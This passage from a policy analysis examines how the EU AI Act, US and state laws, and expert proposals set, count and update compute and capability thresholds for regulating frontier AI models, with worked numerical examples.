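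A model can pass 10^23 FLOP without being a general-purpose model. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't qualify because it can only transcribe speech. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

### When another company modifies the model

The Act doesn't specify when a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result. Under the guidelines, the company normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified model is presumed to be one too, and the company must notify the Commission. If the original wasn't a systemic-risk model, the company's duties cover only the modification.

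The European Commission chose a fraction because training a large model on new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed number would therefore treat the same kind of modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the test today.

California's law leaves it unclear what happens when one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. Under the one-third rule, the second company isn't the provider, because it added less than a third of the original amount, or 3 × 10^25.

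If the second company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for an original model with systemic risk. The same modification is then six times the limit, so the second company has the full set of systemic-risk duties. The original developer can therefore affect its customers' legal position by keeping its compute secret. For an original model without systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

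The rule also leaves a small gap. Suppose training the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company modifies it using another 2 × 10^24. The combined total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the original model is below it and the second company added less than a third of the original compute. On a literal reading, nobody has to notify the Commission. The Commission could still intervene, because the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk, and the one-third fraction is only an indicator of such a change.

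### How the counting rule can decide the outcome

For the 10^25 threshold, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whose growing share of training makes the choice important. It also includes the compute for generating synthetic training text that isn't public, even the text that the developer throws away. The European Commission excludes, among other things:

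- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing a model for dangers or measuring its performance
- experiments that only teach the researchers something
- training a parent model that the developer later uses for distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning

Suppose a company plans a model called Tern, with 400 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens of training text. Training takes 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 3.5 × 10^12, or 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of the text is synthetic. The company generated five trillion tokens with its own older model, which has 200 billion parameters, and kept the best tenth. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for training, so this step took another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the older model had taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

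| What counts | Tern's total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and all the private synthetic text (the Commission's rule) | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Training and only the synthetic text that the company kept | 8.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Training alone, if the synthetic text is public | 8.4 × 10^24 | No |
| Training, all the synthetic text and the older model's training | 1.64 × 10^25 | Yes |

Tern is above the threshold only because the Commission counts the discarded text. Based on the third row, the company might get below the threshold by publishing the text Tern was trained on, which is an odd solution. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer may not be able to distinguish it from other public text. That makes sense for text a developer finds online, but much less for text it generated itself, and the guidelines don't separate the two cases.

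Excluding parent models matters even more for Wren. If its teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train, counting that compute would put Wren far above the threshold. The Commission has warned that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, so it could bring Wren under the presumption by deleting one line from a document that no legislature voted on. The presumption would then also cover every harmless model distilled from a large one.

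Providers can also rely on an estimate if they honestly believe it is accurate to within 30%. A provider whose real total is 1.2 × 10^25 could therefore estimate 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith and not notify anyone.

### Where guidance stops

The July 2025 guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They matter because the Commission alone enforces these duties and has said it will follow the guidelines in doing so. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a case about cartel fines, the Court held that the Commission can't depart from its own published guidelines without good reasons. A provider who follows the 2025 guidelines is therefore fairly safe from enforcement by the Commission, though a court could still interpret the Act differently.

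Guidance can't contradict the statute. The Commission could set a threshold of 10^23 in its guidance because the Act gives no figure for classifying a model as general-purpose, but it couldn't use that guidance to raise the Act's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk to 10^26.

The guidelines may already be narrower than the Act in one place. In the European Commission's text of Article 52, a provider must notify if its model has high-impact capabilities, however much compute was used to train it. In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission limits this duty to models that pass 10^25 FLOP and to certain modifications of models already in the category. The developer of a leading model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP could rely on the footnote, but a court might well prefer the Act's wording.

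Under *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), US federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since.

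Suppose Congress sets a threshold of 10^26 operations "used to train" a model, and an agency issues guidance that counts the compute used to generate synthetic text. Before 2024, a court would have asked whether that reading was reasonable. Now it would decide for itself which reading is best, and a developer challenging the guidance might win. The agency's position would weaken further if it revised its guidance every year to keep up with new training methods, because courts find an agency's view more persuasive when it is consistent. Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by expressly giving the agency power to define training compute. *Loper Bright* allows such delegations, within statutory and constitutional limits.

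The decision doesn't govern how state courts read state laws. California's Supreme Court held in *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998) that the weight of an agency's interpretation depends on the circumstances, and that courts make the final decision on what a law means. If a California agency published its view on whose training run counts under SB 53, a developer could still persuade a court to reject it.

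### Weighing speed and fairness against cost

The guidelines took 87 days, less than half the six to seven months that a delegated act would probably take. But the Commission has used this faster process only once, and the guidelines apparently haven't been updated since July 2025, though training methods have changed a good deal. The process also left companies little time to prepare. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that companies never saw a full draft, only a "preliminary approach", and the final text came 15 days before the duties began.

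The best argument for a presumption is probably that it is fairer in individual cases. If the developer of Heron, the harmless writing assistant, offered it in the EU in 2029, the developer could get Heron out of the systemic-risk category by showing that it was far behind the frontier. California's law doesn't allow this. But the developer would need people who can forecast and interpret test results, and lawyers to present them, and it would carry the full duties while it waited. The companies with the best cases for rebuttal are often small ones with ordinary models, and they have the least money to spend on this work.

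Large developers also benefit from contact with the AI Office. The Office encourages informal cooperation during training, particularly from providers of systemic-risk models, and a company in regular contact with officials will learn which arguments convince them. A newcomer can't learn this from earlier cases, because Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish the reasons for its decisions. Publishing them with confidential details removed would take little effort and help smaller companies most.

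Officials also depend on what developers tell them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who object that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations and want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can fine providers for misleading answers and evaluate models itself. But it would have to suspect a problem first, and a developer who wrongly reports 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP may never attract its attention.

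Rebuttals work acceptably when a few unusual models exceed the threshold. If a hundred ordinary models exceeded it, the Commission would need to review a hundred rebuttals to achieve what one delegated act could, and any provider that didn't submit a rebuttal would keep its duties.

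## Technical standards and outside measures named in AI laws

A law can also leave some of its content to a document written outside the legislature, such as a technical standard. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. A static reference names one edition of the document, and later editions have no legal effect until somebody changes the law. A dynamic reference covers later editions automatically, so whoever revises the document also changes the law.

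### One clause in two versions

Suppose a state with California's threshold of 10^26 operations leaves the counting method to an imaginary Compute Accounting Standard. A static clause would read:

> A developer shall calculate training compute by the method in the 2027 edition of the Compute Accounting Standard.

A dynamic clause differs by a few words:

> A developer shall calculate training compute by the method in the most recent edition of the Compute Accounting Standard.

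Like the European Commission's guidelines, the 2027 edition leaves out the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. In 2029 the standards committee publishes a new edition that includes it. Wren, a hypothetical distilled model, took 4 × 10^24 operations to train. If its teacher took 10^26, Wren's total under the new edition is 1.04 × 10^26.

The threshold stays at 10^26 under both clauses. Wren becomes a frontier model under the dynamic clause as soon as the new edition comes out, but stays outside the law under the static clause until the legislature replaces "2027" with "2029".

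### Harmonised standards in the EU

Article 40 of the EU's AI Act uses static references that the Commission can replace. The Commission requests a standard, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write it, and the law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the duties it covers. In its request for the AI standards, the Commission restated that this presumption applies only to standards "the references of which have been published in the Official Journal", the EU's legal gazette. This condition fixes which edition of a standard the law refers to.

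Each reference names an edition, such as EN 18286:2026. If CEN and CENELEC revised that standard in 2029, companies following the new edition would get no presumption of conformity until the Commission published a new reference. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials first check whether the substance of each finished standard accurately reflects the Act.

Article 41 of the EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, lets the Commission write technical requirements itself, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. It must also not expect to publish a reference to a suitable harmonised standard within a reasonable time. A committee of member states votes on the draft. A company that doesn't follow common specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent, whereas harmonised standards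 are voluntary. The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power for AI by early December 2026, though it would have had grounds to consider it.

The European Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023. By October 2025 they were so late that the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopted emergency measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

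The first standard approved was EN 18286, which covers the quality management systems that providers of high-risk AI must have. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission then published the standard's reference, which took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. It appears to have been the only AI standard with a published reference as of early December.

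The late standards had already changed the law by then. The second recital of the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes a heavier compliance burden than legislators expected in part to the delay. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with a latest possible date for each group of systems. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension. With fixed dates, companies may have to comply without standards, but slow work on the standards does not delay the law.

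Harmonised standards cannot change the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold, because Article 40 covers how a company shows that it meets its duties, while Article 51 determines which models have systemic risk. A legislature could still apply the method used for harmonised standards to a threshold, by having an official approve each new edition of a measuring standard before it took legal effect.

### The NIST framework in state laws

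American states have mostly preferred dynamic references. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary advice on finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024.

Texas's AI law, in effect since 1 January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review. To use the defence, the company must also substantially comply with "the most recent version" of the generative AI profile or with another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as originally signed, gave credit for following "the latest version" of the main framework.

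Under this wording, a federal agency can change the terms of a state defence. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. If NIST made matching cuts to the profile, a company in Texas could drop the corresponding checks and keep its defence, without any vote in the Texas legislature. If NIST made the profile stricter, a company might temporarily lose its defence while it worked through the changes. Both effects are limited because Texas also accepts other frameworks and the word "substantially" allows small gaps.

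### Letting private bodies write law

NIST answers to an elected president, but CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes. The inquiry followed a complaint from a civil society group. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group objected that the two bodies needn't publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and that the Commission hadn't ensured a balance of interests. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, shows that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took at least the transparency complaint seriously.

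The emergency measures drew more criticism because they moved work from a large committee to a small group. The law firm CMS reports that some of the drafters expected the faster process to seriously harm standardisation. Supporters replied that the measures were temporary and that the public could still comment on the drafts. Consumers also had some representation, since experts from the consumer organisation ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning.

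The Commission's best reply is that a standard has no legal effect until Commission officials have reviewed it. The review of EN 18286 took several months, so it was probably more than a formality. But after waiting more than three years for a standard, the Commission would find it hard to reject a mediocre one.

US constitutional law similarly distinguishes advising from deciding. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set binding wages and hours for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a federal commission to rely on a private company's financial projections because the commission made the final decision.

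State courts apply their own constitutions, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court struck down a dynamic reference in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017). The state's workers' compensation law required doctors to rate injuries by "the most recent edition" of a guide from the American Medical Association. A worker rated below 50% could lose the status of being totally disabled, and the rating could depend on the edition used. The court held that the legislature had unconstitutionally given its power to the association. The legislature responded in 2018 by naming the sixth edition, second printing, and lowering the threshold to 35%.

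A compute threshold tied to "the most recent edition" of a private standard could be challenged on the same ground in Pennsylvania, because a new edition could impose duties on a company. Texas's defence is safer because no company has to use it, and also because NIST is a public agency.

### Reading the standard and naming its edition

People affected by a law should be able to read it, but standards bodies fund much of their work by selling copies of their standards. DIN (2026), the German standards body, offers the German edition of EN 18286 from 149.80 euros. That is a trivial sum for an AI developer but a bigger expense for a rejected job applicant who wants to know how the maker of the hiring software should have managed the software.

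In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The EU's Court of Justice held that such standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose them. The judgment gave people a strong basis for requesting standards from the Commission, but it didn't abolish copyright in them or require the standards bodies to publish them all online for free.

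Standards bodies usually reply that without sales, the money would have to come from governments or from the companies whose experts write the drafts, which would give both more influence. NIST avoids the problem because taxpayers fund it and its framework is free.

An additional rule prevents US federal agencies from using dynamic references in their regulations. The Office of the Federal Register has to approve any document an agency incorporates, and its rules state that the reference "is limited to the edition of the publication that is approved". To adopt a later edition, the agency has to amend its regulation. This gives companies certainty about what they must follow, but some federal workplace safety rules still refer to standards from the 1960s. The limit applies only to agencies, so Congress could use a dynamic reference in a statute, as state legislatures already do.

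### A capability score in place of compute

Naming an outside measure in a law would be more useful if the measure could replace training compute altogether. A threshold based on a model's ability wouldn't have to fall every year as training became more efficient. It could also cover a model such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which performed better than Grok-3 with a small fraction of the compute.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls for regulators to judge high-impact capabilities with suitable technical tools, which gives the EU a legal basis for using them. In October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre published reports that include several proposals from outside experts for such tools. One of them, *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation*, suggests testing four areas of cognition, including quantitative and logical reasoning, to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

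*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) makes the most concrete proposal for the systemic-risk category. It combines several benchmarks into one score. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of test results that best explains the differences between models. The paper's example uses more than 30 models and four tests. To calculate a model's score, the regulator would write each result as a fraction from 0 to 1, multiply it by the test's weight, add the four products and subtract 5.25.

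| Test | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Hard science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Simple programming | 1.98 |

The regulator would choose a reference model at the edge of the category, and that model's score would become the threshold. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, the threshold is 0.99. A model with results of 0.70, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.85 scores 1.04, which is above the threshold. If the same model got five more of HumanEval's 164 problems wrong, it would score 0.98 and fall below it.

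Most developers would not need to run every test. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would immediately fall outside the category, and the expensive tests of programming agents would come last. These percentages are illustrative.

Developers near the threshold would have a reason to do badly on the test on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputational damage to discourage this. They would also let the regulator's results override the developer's if the regulator got much better performance by the same method. Reputation is probably a weak deterrent for a developer that could publish good results on other tests.

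They also recommend updating the tests, thresholds and instructions every six months. If the Commission put each basket of benchmarks in a delegated act, the next basket would be due before the current one took effect, because a delegated act would ordinarily take about 28 weeks from a finished draft. Guidance would be faster but wouldn't bind a court.

Even an up-to-date general score might fail to flag Wren, which is dangerous in biology but otherwise mediocre. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, therefore proposes a second trigger based on safety benchmarks, which test for specific harms. He recommends assessing both high general capabilities and harmful tendencies.

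However, his plan for saving money undermines this. Models would first get a cheap screening test of general ability, with some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored low on ability and passed those checks would generally skip the detailed tests, including the one for biological weapons, unless their developer intended them for a high-risk field. Wren could therefore miss the only test that would show why it is dangerous. Adding a short biology test to the first stage would fix this, at some extra cost to every developer.

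Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature and that fixed ones will become obsolete as models improve. For loss of control, he points to the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the agent completes half the time.

### What happened to the tests in 2026

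Hobbhahn and colleagues' wider basket included SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026, four months after the Joint Research Centre published the proposal, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those problems, or about 82, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A model that solved all 500 correctly might therefore score as little as 84% and fall below a legal threshold set at 85%.

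The audit also found that leading models' training data included some of the problems. A legal test should be public so that developers can check how their models score, but the answers can then end up in training data, a dilemma for legislators that technical standards don't create. Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks, with hidden questions as an optional check.

Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, unpublished. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch still found errors in 42% of the problems and released a corrected version in June 2026. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on that tier, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*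 (2026). A statute that named the corrected tier in June would have needed a new measure within about three months.

Even when a benchmark's questions are sound, a model's score can depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports both results and treats the lower one as the fair comparison between companies. A regulator worried about danger might prefer the higher score, since it is closer to what the model can do with good supporting software. A law with a threshold of 80% would have to specify the harness. For the same reason, the instructions in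 Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal specify even the number of runs.

### How a revised measure can change a model's status

Suppose a law had covered every model with a time horizon above five hours. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks, METR raised the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). In March it made a correction, explained in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 16 minutes, and any cut above 6.25% would put it below five hours.

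| Date | METR's estimate | Status if the law names the November 2025 method | Status if the law names the latest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | Not covered | Not covered |
| January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | Not covered | Covered |
| March 2026 | Between 4 h 16 min and 5 h 20 min | Not covered | Not covered if the cut was more than 6.25% |

Under the dynamic reference, Anthropic would have gained duties in January and perhaps lost them in March without changing the model. If it had failed to report an incident in February, its lawyers would argue that the correction proved the model had never passed five hours. The regulator would reply that the duty depended on the figure METR had published at the time.

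The static reference avoids this dispute, but courts and regulators would have to keep using a method that METR had replaced. METR might not publish figures by the old method for newer models, and then nobody could reliably tell whether the law covered those models.

Neither version accounts for the uncertainty in the estimate. METR's 95% interval for its November figure ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the model could have been far below the threshold or far above it. A threshold set high enough to follow the frontier would be even harder to apply. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that range.

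A legislature that still wanted to use the measure could name one method and let an agency adopt later versions, as Article 40 does for standards. It could also apply each revision only to duties that arise after the agency adopts it. Agency adoption would answer most of the objection about private lawmaking, because METR would supply the evidence and a public official would decide its legal effect. But the agency would need staff who could judge whether a revision was sound, and a developer just above the threshold could challenge both the number and the method behind it.

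## Formulas and review calendars that move a threshold

A legislature that keeps training compute as its measure can write a formula into the law so that the threshold moves with the largest training runs, or it can require officials to reconsider the number on fixed dates. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), one of the six studies that the Commission's Joint Research Centre published in October 2025, weighs both methods. The study recommends raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP, but the four researchers are outside experts, and the Centre's editors stress that the opinions aren't the Commission's position.

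### Aiming for the top 10 to 20 models

Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of ability, because algorithmic efficiency keeps improving. Regulators also have a limited number of people who can evaluate models properly, and under the current threshold of 10^25 those people would have to review many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They concede that 10^25 could still be reasonable if the EU wanted to oversee a broader range of models.

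Setting a threshold to cover a certain rank of models, such as the top 20, also gives the number a reason. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, objected in 2024 that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 had a clear scientific justification. With a top-20 aim, anyone with good data can check whether the number still works by counting the models above it, but predicting that count is much harder. The study's projections for models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007.

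For dangerous models trained with little compute, Erben and colleagues would rely on the Commission's power to designate models by decision, and would lower the threshold only as a last resort. California has no such power.

The study compares three ways of keeping a threshold current.

| Design | How the threshold moves | Faults that Erben and colleagues find |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run | Developers find it harder to plan, leading laboratories may disclose information selectively to move it, and it may miss gains in algorithmic efficiency |
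| Scheduled review | On fixed dates, after consulting industry and experts | Developers may time their work and disclosures around the dates, and the dates may be too far apart |
| Standing assessment | Whenever a permanent expert body sees reason to change it | The body needs skilled staff and rules to keep it accountable, companies may face unexpected duties, and developers may reveal abilities at a convenient moment without releasing the model |

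The researchers tentatively prefer assessment by a standing body, because permanent staff would notice trends between reviews and build expertise that an occasional committee wouldn't. Their summary also recommends reviews twice a year, which is compatible with a standing body if that body carries them out and can call an extra one after a breakthrough. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how fast efficiency is rising. The AI Office could do this work now, but a delegated act changing the threshold would ordinarily take longer than the six months between reviews.

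### One tenth of the largest run

A formula avoids that delay. The simplest relative threshold is:

T = k × C

where T is the threshold, C is the compute of the largest known training run, and k is a fraction that the legislature chooses. Erben and colleagues give the example of one order of magnitude below the largest run, so k = 0.1.

If C is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's projection for Grok 4, then the threshold T is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a company then trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, T rises to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the law immediately stops covering every model between the old and new thresholds.

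| Model | Training compute | Above T when C is 5 × 10^26? | Above T when C is 2 × 10^27? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (estimate) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative estimate) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | No |
| Egret (hypothetical) | 3 × 10^25 | No | No |
| Wren (hypothetical) | 4 × 10^24 | No | No |

Claude Opus 4 would be as capable, and as risky to misuse, the day after the change as the day before. The change is acceptable if the regulator wants to study the newest models and learn what is coming. It is harder to justify if the law is meant to prevent harm, though Erben and colleagues point out that society may adapt to a given ability, for instance by using other AI models to defend against it.

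The choice of k determines how long a leading model stays under the law. If the largest run grows g-fold a year, a model that starts as the largest falls below the threshold after log(1/k) / log(g) years. With fivefold growth, that is about 17 months for k = 0.1 and nearly three years for k = 0.01. If growth slowed to twofold a year, a model would stay under the law for more than three years even with k = 0.1.

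A relative threshold deals well with over-capture. The hypothetical Heron, with a hundredth of the leading models' compute, would fall far below T without anyone having to pass a bill, issue a regulation or review a rebuttal. Planning also seems less of a problem than the study suggests, provided C is the largest run to date. C can then only rise, which may unexpectedly free a developer from duties but can't add new ones.

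If the figure can only rise, one unusually large training run could keep the threshold too high for years. OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and if other developers did the same, an old record could leave the best new models below the threshold. A legislature could count only runs from the past two years, but the threshold could then fall, which would make it hard for developers to plan.

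Erben and colleagues suggest using the overall trend among frontier models instead of a single run. For example, C could be the median of the five largest known runs. Suppose these are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 × 10^26, so the median is 3 × 10^26 and T is 3 × 10^25. A new run of 2 × 10^27 would raise the median only to 4 × 10^26 and T to 4 × 10^25. If C were the single largest run, the new run would quadruple T.

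It isn't clear whether the Commission could put such a formula into Article 51 by delegated act. The formula would still measure training compute, which supports the Commission's power to adopt it. But an opponent could argue that the power to amend a threshold only lets the Commission choose a level, and that a formula would hand that choice to whichever company trains the largest model.

### How many models each kind would cover

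Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast for GovAI that 103 to 306 models would be above 10^25 by the end of 2028. They made the same calculation for relative thresholds. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 by the end of the year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
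| All models above 10^26 by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models during the year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The counts for the fixed thresholds include models from earlier years, whereas the count in the last row restarts each January. It is fairer to compare only new models, and for 2028 the medians imply about 34 above 10^26 and 15 above the relative threshold. Fifteen a year is in the middle of Erben and colleagues' target range of 10 to 20. The median total above a fixed 10^26 passes 20 during 2026, so that threshold meets the target only briefly. If the Commission adopted 10^26 in mid-2027, the threshold would probably cover too many models for the study's purpose from the first day.

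The last row is flat largely because of Kumar and Manning's assumptions. They first project the world's total AI compute, which grows about 4.1× a year in their median case, and allocate 30 to 40% of it to training released models. They then assume that the largest training run takes between 5 and 50% of each year's training compute and that the rest is divided among smaller models in roughly the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. If those proportions hold, the number of models near the largest one has to stay roughly constant, however fast total compute grows.

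Kumar and Manning's check against past data offers some support, since the observed counts for 2020 to 2023 all fall within the model's 90% intervals. But those counts were 7, 19, 16 and 11, so a regulator should expect more variation than the medians imply. The forecast also relies on an Epoch AI database of notable models, which leaves out some models, especially smaller ones. Kumar and Manning add that whether a relative threshold is better depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier.

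They also suggest freezing the formula for three months at a time to make it usable. In their example, the regulator would look up the largest existing model at the start of a quarter, and the rules would cover any model trained in that quarter with at least a tenth of that model's compute.

### The export rule of January 2025

The United States briefly had a rule with a moving threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. Among other things, it controlled exports of the weights of advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a developer adjusts during training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model anywhere.

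The control initially applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The bureau exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, saying in the Federal Register that it wanted to address only the most serious risks from the most advanced models. It also exempted closed models less advanced than the best open one, presumably because restricting them would achieve little if foreigners could download an equally good model for free. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the result as a scale that could "float upwards" as developers published stronger open models.

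Lawyers summarised the exemption in ways that could lead to opposite results. Perkins Coie said a closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than the minimum needed to match the most advanced open-weight model. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg said the exemption covered closed models that were less powerful than the best open ones, even if their training took more than 10^26 operations.

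Suppose the rule had still applied in September 2025 and the best open model had been DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which beat Grok-3 on tests with less than a hundredth of Grok-3's compute. By Perkins Coie's description, the rule would have controlled Grok-3, because it used far more compute than the minimum needed to match DeepSeek's model. By the other firm's description, the rule would have exempted Grok-3, because it was weaker than DeepSeek's model. A threshold that follows the compute of open models rises only if their developers keep using more compute, and the best open developers have been unusually good at improving their models without using more.

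The rule had another relative test for closed models built on open ones. The control applied if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. For an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit on extra training is about 6.7 × 10^25.

A company could classify its own model, using guidance from the bureau and technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask the bureau to classify it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff thought companies might find self-classification very difficult. Other companies' decisions could also change the threshold. For example, a Chinese developer could presumably have loosened American export controls by releasing a strong enough open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

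This was never tested in practice, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most compliance duties were due to begin. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* now lists it as defunct.

The Trump administration's voluntary framework for testing new models also uses a relative standard, but without a formula. It covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), whose sources said "state-of-the-art" had no clear definition. South Korea's decree has the same weakness. Such wording never goes out of date, but a developer can't calculate whether it applies.

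### Formulas that already work in other laws

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger in the United States to notify the government. Amendments passed in 2000 require the Federal Trade Commission to adjust the thresholds every year in line with gross national product, as Mondaq explains. The minimum deal size, originally $50 million, rose from $126.4 million in 2025 to $133.9 million in 2026, according to Steptoe & Johnson PLLC's *FTC’s 2026 Adjustments to HSR Filing Thresholds* (2026). The agency published the new figures on 16 January, and they took effect on 17 February.

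The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the increase is about 5.9% and the index isn't adjusted for inflation. The firm also says that the threshold that applies is the one in force when a deal closes, not when the companies file. An AI formula would need a similar rule, because T could change between the start of a training run and the model's release. Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) says the thresholds tend to rise every year except in recessions, so companies can roughly predict the next one.

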